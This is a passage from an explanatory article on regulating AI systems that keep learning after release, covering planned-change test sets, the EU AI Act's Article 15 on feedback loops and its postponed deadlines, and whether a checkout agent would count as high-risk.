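This sets the test for an update before the data arrive. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided that accuracy on a fixed set of scans stays above a stated level. The company can't lower that level later because a promising version missed it. A fixed set can become less reliable with repeated use, so a good plan would also say how often the company may use it and when it will replace the scans. The approach suits changes that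 someone can describe in advance, so it is hard to apply to an agent that writes its own notes.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so a holdout, a correction for the system's own influence or a pause in learning might each satisfy it. Like the FDA, the Act allows for planned changes. If the developer specified a change at the first assessment and documented it, the change does not trigger a new assessment.

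The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither rule would cover the checkout agent, because an online shop's checkout is not a medical device and the Act does not class it as high-risk. The Act would class it as high-risk if the shop offered payment in instalments and let the AI judge which customers were creditworthy. The system would then have repayment data only from the customers it had accepted, which is the kind of loop that developers must address under Article 15.
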